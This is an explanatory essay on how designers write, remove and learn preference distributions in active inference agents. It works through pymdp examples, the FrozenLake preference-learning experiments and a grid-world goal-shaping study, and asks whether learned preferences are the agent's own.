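# Designer-written preferences in artificial active inference agents

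## What a preference distribution is, and what it would mean for it to be the agent's own

Active inference is a framework for describing how an agent perceives, learns and acts. It comes from theoretical neuroscience, where its best-known proponent is Karl Friston of University College London, and researchers also use it to build simulated agents and robots. The agent carries a probabilistic model of its world. It revises its estimates to fit what it observes, and it acts to bring its later observations in line with the model. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists applications including reading, eye movements, addiction and the video game Doom.

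An agent that acts to fit a model behaves purposefully only if the model favours some observations over others. The preference distribution specifies which ones. It is a probability distribution over outcomes, high for those the agent is to bring about and low for those it is to avoid. According to Da Costa and colleagues, humans are born with preferences of this kind, such as one for a body temperature around 37 °C. An artificial agent is not, and usually a person types the distribution in, often as a handful of numbers. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that these agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so someone has to specify it beforehand. They add that the literature has hardly addressed how to do this.

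### The generative model and the loop that uses it

A generative model is the agent's probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world change and how they produce observations. It is separate from the real environment, which active inference researchers call the generative process, and it can be wrong about that environment. Most of the agents discussed here use a standard kind of model, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the world changes in discrete steps, each new state depends only on the previous state and the action taken, and the agent receives observations but doesn't see the states directly.

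Four components, each with a conventional letter, make up the model that a programmer writes. Conor Heins, in *Tutorial 1*, a lesson for the Python library pymdp, builds all four for an agent on a grid of three tiles by three:

- A, the likelihood, holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. On the plain grid, standing on a tile always produces the observation of that tile. Heins also shows a blurred version, where the top-left corner looks like itself or like either of two neighbours, with a probability of one third each.
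- B, the transitions, holds the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. The actions are up, down, left, right and stay, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.
- C, the preferences, has one entry for each observation. Heins marks a single tile as the desired one.
- D holds the agent's initial belief about which state it starts in.

With these in place the agent runs a loop. First it infers states: it takes the latest observation and computes a distribution Q(s) over the hidden states that could have produced it. Exact computation is often out of reach, so the agent looks for the Q that makes a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

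$$F = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s|o)] - \log P(o)$$

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero when the two are the same, so lowering F moves Q towards the correct answer. The second term, −log P(o), is the "surprise" of the observation. Da Costa and colleagues warn that this is a technical word and does not imply that the agent consciously experiences surprise. They say the same of "belief", which in this literature means a probability distribution, not the kind of opinion people hold.

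Then the agent infers policies. A policy here is a sequence of actions that the agent evaluates as a whole, whereas in reinforcement learning the word means a mapping from states to actions. For each policy, the agent uses B to predict the states it would pass through and A to predict what it would observe there, then gives the result a score G. It turns the scores into probabilities, with lower G making a policy more likely. It acts on these probabilities, receives a new observation and starts again. In this basic scheme, the agent uses C only in the second step, to work out what to do, and not in the first, when it works out where it is.

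### From a list of numbers to a distribution

Programmers usually write C as a vector of arbitrary numbers and let a function called the softmax turn it into probabilities:

$$P(o_i|C) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}}$$

In *Tutorial 2*, for example, Heins sets up a two-armed bandit, a gambling task with two levers, one of which pays out more often. The three possible results are Null (nothing happened), Loss and Reward, and Heins gives them the entries 0, −4 and 2. Exponentiating these entries yields 1, about 0.018 and about 7.39. Dividing each by their sum gives a preference distribution of roughly 11.9% for Null, 0.2% for Loss and 87.9% for Reward.

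The preference distribution depends only on the differences between entries. Adding 10 to all three entries multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division removes, so the distribution doesn't change. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) makes this point by describing log preferences as fixed only up to an additive constant. The natural unit for the differences is the nat, and a gap of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Reward is 6 nats above Loss, so it is about 403 times as probable under the preference distribution. Multiplying the entries does change the distribution. Doubling all three raises Reward from 88% to 98%, which gives the agent a sharper preference for the same outcome. If all the entries are equal, the distribution is flat and the agent has no preference.

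### How the agent scores a policy

The score G is the expected free energy. In its commonest form it has two parts:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P(o|C)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the distance between what the agent predicts it will observe under policy π and the preference distribution. Minimizing risk favors policies that lead to preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty (entropy, written H) about what the agent would observe in the states it expects to visit. Minimizing ambiguity favors policies that lead to clear observations. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark.

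On Heins's grid, the agent stands on the centre tile and prefers the tile to its right. For a move right, the predicted observation matches the preferred one, so G is 0. For a move left, G is 36.84, so the agent goes right with near certainty. Heins wrote C directly as probabilities, 1 for the desired tile and 0 for the rest, which makes the exact divergence for a move left infinite. The code gives 36.84, the natural logarithm of 10<sup>16</sup>, because it replaces zero with a tiny constant. A softmax would avoid this problem because it never produces a zero. Ambiguity adds nothing to G for either move, because every tile on this grid is clear. Stepping onto the blurred corner would add the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 nats.

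The same quantity has a second common form. Risk contains the entropy of the predicted observations with a minus sign, and if one moves that entropy over to the ambiguity term, the result is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}[\log P(o|C)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Pragmatic value, also called extrinsic value, is the average log preference of the outcomes the agent expects. Epistemic value, or expected information gain, is how much the agent expects coming observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. An agent with a flat C has no pragmatic reason to choose one action over another, but it still has an epistemic reason.

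Heins's bandit shows the two values pulling on one decision. The agent does not know which arm is better and gives each a probability of one half. It can pull an arm, wait, or ask for a hint. According to its model the better arm pays out 80% of the time and the hint is right 70% of the time. The scores for its first move follow from these settings, counting only the Null, Loss and Reward observations, since the agent has no preference among the others:

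| Entry for Loss | First move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | G (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | Ask for a hint | −2.13 | 0.08 | 2.05 |
| −4 | Pull an arm | −3.13 | 0.19 | 2.94 |
| 0 | Ask for a hint | −2.24 | 0.08 | 2.16 |
| 0 | Pull an arm | −1.24 | 0.19 | 1.05 |

With Loss at −4, Heins's agent asked for a hint twice and then pulled the right arm for the other eight turns. It switched because the second hint raised the average entry of C it could expect for pulling the favoured arm from −0.28 to +0.24, above the 0 for another hint. When Heins raised the entry for Loss to 0, the agent pulled an arm at once. These are single runs, and Heins also changed the environment between them, making the hints less reliable and the better arm more rewarding. But the agent makes its first move before it gets any feedback from the environment, so the change in C is enough to explain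 why that move differed.

Curiosity is only a small part of why the agent takes the hint. Epistemic value explains why it asks for a hint instead of waiting. Pulling an arm would be more informative than the hint (0.19 nats versus 0.08), but the −4 keeps the agent from doing so.

### Several formulas with one name

The term "expected free energy" does not always refer to the same quantity. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, so C describes the states the agent should be in rather than the observations it should receive. Da Costa and colleagues treat risk over observations as an approximation to risk over states that is accurate when a certain divergence between the two is small.

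Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, worked out how four published versions of expected free energy relate. Risk over observations plus ambiguity equals the pragmatic and epistemic form given above. Risk over states plus ambiguity is always at least as large as those two, and equals a fourth version built from entropy and expected energy. The two pairs agree when each state produces its own unmistakable observation, as on Heins's plain grid, and can differ otherwise. Neither pair is clearly the right starting point. Champion and colleagues find a proper derivation in the literature only for the version over states, but the other pair cannot be recovered from it. The version over observations yields all four, but its justification is its intuitive appeal.

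As a result, a designer can choose preferences over observations that no preferences over states can produce. Suppose there are two states, and the agent's observations correctly identify each one 60% of the time. The designer wants the agent to see the first observation 80% of the time, but even an agent that is always in the first state sees it only 60% of the time. Solving the equations anyway gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1 for the two states. An agent with preferences over observations alone still works, as Champion and colleagues stress. Problems arise when someone wants one agent to have preferences over both observations and states, or switches between versions of the formula and expects the same behaviour.

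A deeper disagreement concerns the information term. *Whence the Expected Free Energy? (2020)* argues that the natural extension of variational free energy into the future is a different function, in which expected information gain has the opposite sign and therefore counts against a policy. Sajid and colleagues accept that such alternatives can be plausible in theory, but they keep the usual formula because the alternative produces agents that do not seek information, and they want to describe curious agents. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but it means that the agent's curiosity also results partly from what researchers wanted the formula to do.

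### How a probability can serve as a desire

Active inference represents an agent's goals as probabilities. The model assigns high probability to preferred outcomes, and the agent selects actions that would make its observations agree with the model. This gives the agent a kind of built-in optimism, whereas a person who wants to be rich does not usually think it likely. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, identify the incentive value of an outcome with its prior log probability, so the agent needs no separate store of values. Da Costa and colleagues call a preference "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards".

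Treating preferences as expectations raises a problem, because expectations should change with evidence. An agent that expects a body temperature of 37 °C but measures 35 °C could warm itself, or it could conclude that 35 °C is normal for it. The second response would be fatal for an animal. The usual remedy is to prevent the agent from revising its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues describe the parameters of innate preferences as infinitely precise, meaning that no amount of experience can change them, while the rest of the model continues to learn. The agent can then close the gap only by acting.

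Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. When a belief does not match the world, the belief should change (mind-to-world fit), whereas a mismatch between a desire and the world calls for changing the world (world-to-mind fit). *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying agency in AI systems, holds that the framework preserves this division, with preferences that encode what the agent "wants" and beliefs that encode what it takes to be true. This is accurate as a description of how the parts function. Both are probability distributions, but only the beliefs are allowed to change to fit the world.

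An agent normally holds two distributions over the same outcomes, a preference and a prediction. On the grid, an agent in the top-left corner may have a preference distribution concentrated on the bottom-right tile while predicting that it will see a neighbouring tile at the next step. Evidence updates the prediction at every step, but the preference distribution, C, stays as the designer left it unless the agent learns its preferences, as later sections describe. Torresan and colleagues characterise risk as the contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. Preferences and predictions can vary independently, as Pezzulo and colleagues illustrate with a restaurant dessert. Learning that one must ask the waiter changes the diner's beliefs about how to get cake but not its appeal, whereas remembering a diet changes the appeal but not those beliefs.

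Researchers disagree about whether C belongs to the generative model. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple (2022)* describes preferences as the priors of the model that characterises the system's behaviour. Champion and colleagues reply that a generative model already implies a distribution over observations, that the preference distribution is a different one, and that older papers blurred the two by writing both as P(o). They call C's distribution a target. A prior looks like something the agent expects, whereas a target sounds much more like an instruction from outside. But the choice of term does little to settle whether the preference is the agent's own, because in pymdp the programmer supplies C as an array alongside A, B and D under either description.

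### Whose preferences?

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative way to give an artificial agent a goal. It uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent learns to maximize the total of these numbers.

Advocates of active inference often distinguish rewards from preferences by where value resides. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) relates rewards to outcomes and treats preferences as an attribute of the agent's beliefs. Sajid and colleagues go further, holding that whether a state is rewarding depends on the agent and not on the environment, although they concede that a reward function can be interpreted as a log preference and vice versa. This is partly right, since two active inference agents in the same maze can have different preference vectors, which make the maze good for one and bad for the other. But "depends on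 the agent" describes only where the numbers are stored and what they do. A designer may still have chosen them for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, and the formula for G does not depend on where C came from.

Philosophers of mind distinguish derived meaning, which depends on how someone uses or interprets a thing, from original meaning, which does not. A red pin on a paper map means "campsite" only because people use it that way, and the same is true of words. The same distinction applies to significance. An outcome has derived significance when it matters only because it matters to someone else, such as a designer or a user. A chess clock running down, for example, matters to the players and not to the clock. An outcome has original significance when it matters regardless of anyone else's purposes, as water does to a thirsty hiker.

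The names Null, Loss and Reward in Heins's bandit fall clearly on the derived side. They are text for a human reader, and the agent would choose exactly as before if they were replaced throughout with Cloud, Rain and Sun. The numbers are harder to place. Unlike the pin on the map, the −4 has an effect even if nobody interprets it, because it keeps the agent off the arms until it has had two hints. But Heins chose −4 only to demonstrate a cautious gambler, and a few lines later he changed it to 0 to demonstrate a bolder one, which a loss no longer deterred. Since Heins wrote C, it remains an open question whether a loss ever mattered to anyone but him.

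## A FrozenLake agent with its preferences written in, removed and learned

To see how an agent behaves without preferences set by its designer, Noor Sajid, Philip Ball, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston used one small task, FrozenLake, and changed where the agent's preferences came from. In *Active Inference*, they first wrote the preferences in, then removed them, and finally let the agent form its own from experience.

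### The lake and the agents

The task is a cut-down version of FrozenLake, a game from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The agent has to fetch a Frisbee from a frozen lake without falling into a hole in the ice. Here the lake is a three-by-three grid of tiles, numbered from 1 in the top-left corner to 9 in the bottom-right. The agent starts on tile 1 and can move left, right, up or down. The Frisbee is on tile 6 and the hole on tile 8, or the other way round, and both tiles are three moves from the start. An episode ends when the agent reaches either tile, or after 15 steps. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100 points and anything else scores nothing.

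The agent's generative model has 18 hidden states, one for each pairing of nine locations with two "contexts", which are the two possible arrangements of Frisbee and hole. At every step the agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative at the hole and neutral elsewhere. Sajid and colleagues gave the agent near-certain knowledge of how its moves work and of what each tile yields in each context. The agent does not know at the start which context it is in, and it gives the two even odds. It carries its belief about the context over from one episode to the next.

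The paper compared this agent with two kinds of reinforcement learning agent. The first kind, a Q-learning agent, keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each move in each position and corrects the table as it goes. It usually takes the move with the highest entry but sometimes moves at random, in case another move is better. One version moved at random 10% of the time throughout, while another started with only random moves and gradually stopped making them. The second kind, a Bayesian agent, keeps probability distributions over how moves work and where the reward is. It draws 50 possible versions of the lake from those distributions, calculates the value of each move in every version, and chooses a move based on the average values.

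### Preferences written in

For the first experiment, the designers set the preference vector to +4 nats for the rewarding outcome and −4 nats for the unrewarding one. They also gave the agent a preference against staying at the start. If the neutral score has an entry of 0, which is an assumption, the softmax works out as follows:

| Score | Entry in C | Exponential | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
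| Positive (Frisbee) | +4 | 54.60 | 0.982 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1.00 | 0.018 |
| Negative (hole) | −4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

The gap between Frisbee and hole is 8 nats, so the Frisbee is e<sup>8</sup>, or about 2,981, times as probable as the hole under the preference distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on the assumption about the neutral score. Sajid and colleagues write that the agent "expects" to be rewarded that many times more at the Frisbee than at the hole. This would be badly wrong as a forecast, because on its first trip the agent predicts that tile 6 is equally likely to hold the hole or the Frisbee.

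On that first trip, going to tile 6 is equally likely to yield +4 or −4, which average to 0, the same as the assumed entry for staying on safe ice. The agent leaves safe ice because of epistemic value. Visiting either tile reveals the context, and resolving a question with two equally likely answers is worth the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 nats. From the second episode on, the agent has learned where the Frisbee is, and it goes there because of the +4.

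Each agent played 200 runs of 500 episodes. In one condition the Frisbee stayed where it was, and in the other it swapped places with the hole five times. The average scores were:

| Agent | Stable lake | Changing lake |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference, preferences written in | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, flat preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
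| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.44 | 65.13 |

Simple arithmetic accounts for the first row. In a stable lake the agent should lose half an episode on average, because its first trip has an even chance of failing. Over 500 episodes, that gives a score of 99.90. In the changing lake it should also lose one episode after each of the five swaps, when it walks confidently into the hole and then infers that the context has changed. That lowers the score to 98.90, which is exactly the reported figure.

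The large gap in the changing lake comes from the generative model, not the preferences. The active inference agent has a variable for the context, so after a swap it only has to infer which of two familiar situations it is in. The Bayesian agent has to outweigh all its earlier evidence for the old location. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with explicit beliefs about the context might perform equally well. The effect of preferences is visible in the first two rows, where the model is the same and only C differs.

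### Preferences removed

The designers removed the preferences by setting the log preference of every outcome to zero. The agent still observes whether its score is positive or negative, but it prefers neither. It reached the Frisbee half the time (see table).

The agent still has an epistemic reason to move, but finding the hole is as informative as finding the Frisbee, because either one reveals where the other is. An agent that seeks only information has no reason to choose one over the other, so it should score 50.

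This motive should run out, however, because after one visit in a stable lake the agent has nothing more to learn about the context. Sajid and colleagues expect its behaviour to lose its purpose over time. Their first experiment shows little sign of this, since an agent that wandered aimlessly would often use up its 15 steps and score well below 50. A second experiment comes closer to showing it. In that experiment, 100 agents played 100 episodes each, again with no preferences or rewards. The active inference agents scored 44.00 and took 8.67 moves on average, while the Bayesian agents scored 39.94 and took 9.17. Q-learning agents walked in circles until time ran out and scored nothing.

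The paper presents the first two results as continued exploration, but averaged over 100 episodes, exploring without preferences looked a lot like moving at random. By calculation, an agent that picked each of the four moves with equal probability would reach the Frisbee in about 39% of episodes and take about 9.2 moves. The Bayesian agents' results are almost identical to this, and the active inference agents' are only slightly better.

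In another condition of the same experiment, the designers kept the penalty for the hole but gave no reward for the Frisbee. None of the agents ever reached either tile. The designers had encoded the penalty as a preference entry of −log 5, about −1.61 nats. Over a single step, a 50% chance of the hole carries an expected penalty of 0.80 nats, slightly more than the 0.69 nats of information that a visit would bring, so the agent avoids both tiles. Staying in the hole for further steps would only add to the penalty. If the designers had set the penalty below about 1.39 nats, the same one-step calculation would favor visiting a tile.

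An agent's drive to gain information affects its behaviour more when it has more to learn. In another simulation by Sajid and colleagues, the agent still had no preferences, but it also had to learn from experience what each tile produces. It went right, right and down to tile 6 without stepping on any tile twice, and in later episodes it took routes that did not overlap with earlier ones. This is much better evidence of purposeful exploration than the scores are. It also shows that an agent can behave in an organised way without preferred outcomes if its designer gives it a formula that assigns value to information.

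### Preferences learned by counting

For the third version, the designers replaced the fixed preference distribution with one that the agent could learn. They represented uncertainty about the preferences with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions, much as one might represent uncertainty about the bias of a coin. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive number per outcome, which works as a count. The designers started every count at 1, which makes every possible preference distribution equally likely.

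Learning consists of adding to the counts. When the agent observes outcome i, the count for that outcome goes up:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \eta\, o_i$$

Here o<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and η is a learning rate, which sets how much weight one observation gets. A programmer can turn the counts into a distribution that the agent can use by taking the average of the Dirichlet, which is each count divided by the total. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) uses the same average for the parts of a generative model that its agents learn.

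This example uses invented numbers and a learning rate of 1. Suppose an agent plays ten episodes, of which seven end in the hole, two at the Frisbee and one when time runs out.

| Ending | Starting count | Endings observed | Final count | Learned preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.62 |
| Frisbee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.23 |
| Time runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |

The agent began with no preference among the endings and now prefers the hole to the Frisbee by a factor of 8 to 3, or about 0.98 nats, although no ending was good or bad for it. This preference is mild compared with the 8-nat preference for the Frisbee that the designers wrote in by hand. To prefer the hole that strongly, this toy agent would have to fall into it about 2,980 times without once reaching the Frisbee.

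Small differences still matter, because the agent acts on its preferences while it is forming them. After a single fall, the toy counts are 2, 1 and 1, so the hole is twice as probable as the Frisbee under the preference distribution. This makes the agent somewhat more likely to return to the hole, and each return adds to the hole's count and makes another return more likely. In the same way, an agent whose first trip ends at the Frisbee becomes more likely to return to the Frisbee.

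### How an agent comes to seek the hole

Sajid and colleagues simulated the preference-learning set-up ten times for two kinds of outcome. Some agents found the hole first and, having no preference against it, learned to seek it. Others kept reaching the Frisbee and learned to seek that. The lake's design strengthened the effect, because an agent that reached either tile stayed there and observed the same score until the 15 steps ended.

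The designers also ran ten simulations in which the agent had to learn both its preferences and what each tile produces. At first every tile attracted it, because it could learn something from each one. As its uncertainty fell, the preference it had learned while exploring came to guide its moves, and after five trials it went straight to the hole.

*Active Inference* jokingly describes the agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". This is a fair summary of the mathematics, except for the word "enjoys". The agent treats its past behaviour as evidence of what it prefers, then acts to make its future behaviour consistent with that evidence. The counts don't represent enjoyment, or anything about the hole except how often the agent has observed it.

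The agent keeps separate counts for each time step, and it learned to prefer safe ice for the first three steps and its final destination from the fourth. The Frisbee and the hole are both three moves away, so the agent could only have observed safe ice during the first three steps. The learning rule therefore stored a fact about the size of the lake as a preference.

### Pepper, the larger version

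An agent has few ways to behave on a grid of nine tiles. In 2021 Sajid, Panagiotis Tigas and others extended the idea to larger environments with a system called Pepper, short for preference learning mechanism. Pepper has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent plays an episode, planning by expected free energy with its current preferences. In the outer loop, it updates those preferences for the next episode by adding what it has just experienced to Dirichlet counts, scaled by a learning rate. The agent receives no external reward at any stage.

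The tests used FrozenLake and a small three-dimensional world, and mainly varied volatility, or how often the environment changed. When the environment stayed the same, the agents formed sharp preferences and acted to satisfy them. When it kept changing, their preferences stayed uncertain and they went on exploring.

The counts explain both results. In a constant environment, an agent keeps meeting the same states, so a few counts grow much larger than the rest. In a volatile one, its experience is spread over many states, so the counts stay close together and the preference distribution stays nearly flat. As in the small lake, an agent with flat preferences chooses actions almost entirely for their epistemic value. Pepper therefore behaves more like the "learned" version of the small agent when its world is repetitive, and more like the "removed" version when it is not. This can be useful,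 since settling into a routine makes sense only where the routine will keep working. Still, the agent settles in a place because it has learned that the place is stable, whether or not the place is good.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2022) call Pepper's mechanism Hebbian, after the idea in neuroscience that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are repeatedly active together. They compared it with a successor, Nore, which stores memories and uses attention and a gate to select which ones update the preferences. They tested Nore in FrozenLake without any outside reward, both with and without volatility, and concluded that it leads to exploratory preferences. With Nore, the agent's preferences depend on both its experiences and a designed procedure for selecting among them.

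### Learned preferences remain unusual

Few active inference researchers have followed this route. *As One and Many* (2024), a paper on groups of active inference agents, describes the preference distribution as usually immutable. In December 2025 Torresan and colleagues still listed a Dirichlet prior over preferences as future work. Newer papers discuss learning at length, but mostly for parts of the model other than preferences. The agents in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* learn A, B and D. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds goals to a model that learns its parameters, and treats the goals as distributions that can be read as exponentiated rewards.

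*Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026), which Friston also co-wrote, separates preferences from learned outcome counts more firmly. It describes agents built from several layers of discrete models, where the upper layers summarise what happens in the lower ones. The agents' preferred outcomes are fixed, not learned from data. The model can include learnable counts over outcomes, labelled c, but Zaghw and colleagues classify these as an "empirical outcome prior" and say explicitly that they are not the agent's preference distribution. The FrozenLake agent uses a single set of counts both as a record of what usually happens and as its preferences.

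In this newer design, influence can even run the other way, from preferences to learning. Before the agent accepts an update to its likelihood (A), it can score the result:

$$G = -I(O;S) - \sum_o P(o)\,\log P(o|C)$$

The first term favours likelihoods under which observations reveal more about hidden states, as measured by I(O;S). The second favours likelihoods that produce preferred outcomes. The agent accepts more of an update when G is lower, so it can reject an otherwise valid update because it implies outcomes the agent does not prefer. The preferences here are fixed and help determine which experience the agent learns from, unlike in FrozenLake, where experience shapes the preferences.

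Preferences can also affect learning without appearing in any learning rule. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulates an agent with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. The agent learns how its body works through Dirichlet counts, while a prewritten rule changes the weight of its preferences. An agent that concentrated on relieving one need passed through a narrower range of bodily states, and its beliefs about the others stayed close to its starting assumptions. This also matters for agents that learn their preferences, because an agent's preferences determine which states it visits and can therefore count.

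### Did the agent acquire preferences of its own?

Sajid and colleagues claim that active inference agents can learn their own reward function, and that this avoids the problem of specifying a reward badly. The first claim has some merit, and a later section discusses the second. The −4 that Heins typed explains why his gambler avoided losses, but no such number explains the hole-seeking agent. Its designers did not choose the hole, and someone who read the program before running it could not tell whether the agent would end up seeking holes or Frisbees, because that depended on what happened to this particular agent.

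On the other hand, the designers decided how experience could change the agent's preferences. They divided its experience into three kinds of score, so it could come to prefer the hole or the Frisbee but never, for example, short routes. They also set the starting counts to 1. If they had set them to 100, the ten endings in the toy calculation would have produced almost equal preferences of 0.345, 0.329 and 0.326. A learning rate near zero would have had a similar effect.

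Most importantly, the designers chose the rule that the agent comes to prefer whatever it experiences. Another designer could have lowered the agent's preference for an outcome each time it occurred. After the same seven falls into the same hole, that agent would seek the Frisbee. Both agents could be said to have learned their preferences from experience, but those preferences would be opposite, because how experience shapes preferences depends on a rule the designer chose.

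People don't choose the mechanisms by which they acquire tastes either, yet a person who grows fond of a town after living there for years has a preference of their own. The fact that a designer wrote the learning rule therefore doesn't show that a learned preference isn't the agent's, but the comparison with people doesn't establish that it is. Footsteps can wear a path across a lawn, and the path can draw more footsteps without anyone having planned the route, but this doesn't mean the route matters to the lawn.

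The hole has no value to the designers, who built the game around avoiding it, so the hole-seeking agent's preference can't get its significance from the designers wanting the agent to go there. That rules out one source of derived significance, though the designers did want a demonstration of preference learning, and the hole-seeker served that purpose well. The example doesn't support the claim that the hole matters to the agent. Sajid and colleagues have a further argument for that claim.

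### Whether achievable outcomes are good for the agent

Sajid and colleagues argue that an agent learns which outcomes it can achieve, and these become its preferences. Because the agent can achieve them, the outcomes "underwrite the agent's viability in that environment", and the agent has found its niche. They say the ultimate goal in active inference is to keep up a coherent way of being and persist over time. In their view, an agent that hides in a hole meets this goal, even though a game designer would say it has failed.

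But an outcome can be achievable and still fatal, like a fall from a cliff. An animal that fell through the ice would die in the cold water before it could learn to prefer the hole. The simulated agent can learn this preference because the hole only gives it a negative score, which it has no preference against, for the rest of the episode. It then starts again on tile 1, unharmed.

Learning also removes a protection that fixed preferences provide. In the standard models, a preference for a body temperature of 37 °C stays the same however often the agent observes 35 °C. Under the counting rule, an agent that observes a harmful state often enough comes to prefer it.

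A defender could answer that the simulation leaves out death. Real organisms that acquire fatal preferences die, so the survivors have mostly learned to prefer things they can live with. This would link achievable outcomes to viability, but through the possibility of dying, not through the counts. No agent in the lake can die, run down or fall apart, so it has nothing to lose in the hole, and the hole can't be good or bad for it. If "persisting" means only that an agent goes on behaving consistently, then the Frisbee-seeker and the hole-seeker persist equally well, and so would an agent that learned to walk in circles.

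## A grid-world agent given the same goal in four forms

The FrozenLake experiments varied where an agent's preferences came from. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan and colleagues instead used four designer-written preference distributions, each describing the same goal tile in a different form.

### Two choices and nine tiles

The grid has the same nine numbered tiles as the small FrozenLake, but no obstacles. Every agent starts on tile 1 and has to reach tile 9.

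One choice is how strongly to concentrate the preference. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on a single tile, while a soft goal spreads it out, giving more to tiles closer to the goal. Torresan and colleagues measured closeness by Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical moves between two tiles. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) uses the Boltzmann rule, a common way to turn a distance or a cost into a preference. For a grid, the rule takes each tile's negative distance from the goal, divides it by a "temperature", and applies a softmax across the tiles. A higher temperature gives a flatter distribution.

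The table compares the rule at a temperature of 1 with a hard goal that puts a probability of 0.92 on tile 9. Both columns are illustrative and do not show the experiment's settings.

| Moves from the goal | Tiles | Hard goal, each tile | Soft goal, each tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.443 |
| 1 | 6, 8 | 0.01 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 | 0.01 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

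The difference is one of degree. Halving the temperature raises the share of tile 9 from 44% to 75%.

The other choice is whether to use goal shaping. Without it, the agent compares every future step with the same distribution, so a policy scores worse for each step spent away from tile 9. With goal shaping, each step has its own distribution. A designer might put the peak on tile 2 after the first move, then on tile 3, tile 6 and finally tile 9. If the goals are hard, the tile for each step gets a probability of 0.92. If they are soft, the probability is highest on that tile and falls gradually with distance from it.

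### What the agents knew and how they did

Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. Each episode has five time steps, so the agent makes four moves. It can choose from four directions at each move, which gives 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 policies, and it scores all of them. Only six policies reach tile 9, by moving right twice and down twice in some order. An agent that picked policies at random would succeed about 2.3% of the time.

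The agents always see which tile they are on. What they lack at the start is B, the knowledge of where each move leads. They are also "action-unaware", meaning that they keep no record of their own moves and have to infer them from the tiles they have seen. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), an earlier paper by Torresan and others, describes the scheme in detail. The agent gives each policy a probability as follows:

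$$Q(\pi) = \text{softmax}\big(-G(\pi) - F(\pi)\big)$$

This grid has no ambiguity, so the expected free energy G is the risk, measured over states, minus a novelty term for how much the agent expects to learn about the effects of its moves. F, the variational free energy of the policy, is high when the policy fits the agent's observations badly or when the agent can't tell where the policy would take it.

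| Goal | Goal shaping | Agents reaching tile 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 100% in every episode from the 8th on |
| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn; below 100% in several episodes, even after the 17th |
| Hard | No | Sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |
| Soft | No | Deeper drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |

Shaping the goal made far more difference than whether it was hard or soft. Among the unshaped agents, those with soft goals reached the final goal 15% of the time and those with hard goals 14.2%. These figures look low because they appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent can reach tile 9 only on the fifth step of an episode, so a perfect agent would score 20%, and a score of 15% means success in about three out of four episodes. With ten agents of each kind, a gap of 0.8 points is weak evidence that soft goals are better.

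The evidence for the drop near episode 50 is stronger, since it also appeared in the earlier paper. In that paper, agents with a single fixed goal on the same grid were all succeeding by about episode 38, but their success rate later fell below 50% in some episodes. Agents that kept a record of their moves showed the same decline with shallower dips, so forgetting one's own actions can't be the whole cause.

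The shaped agents succeeded but learned less about the grid. They settled on one route, whereas the unshaped agents eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues compared each agent's learned transition probabilities with the true ones and concluded that the unshaped agents gained a broader knowledge of what their moves do. They suggest that such agents might cope better if something blocked a path, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

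### Why an untried policy can look better than one that works

In the unshaped agents, some policies that fail the task ended up with lower expected free energy than the six that solve it, and some even became more probable overall. The earlier paper reported the same pattern but did not explain it. Torresan and colleagues trace it to risk, the part of expected free energy that is supposed to favour reaching the goal.

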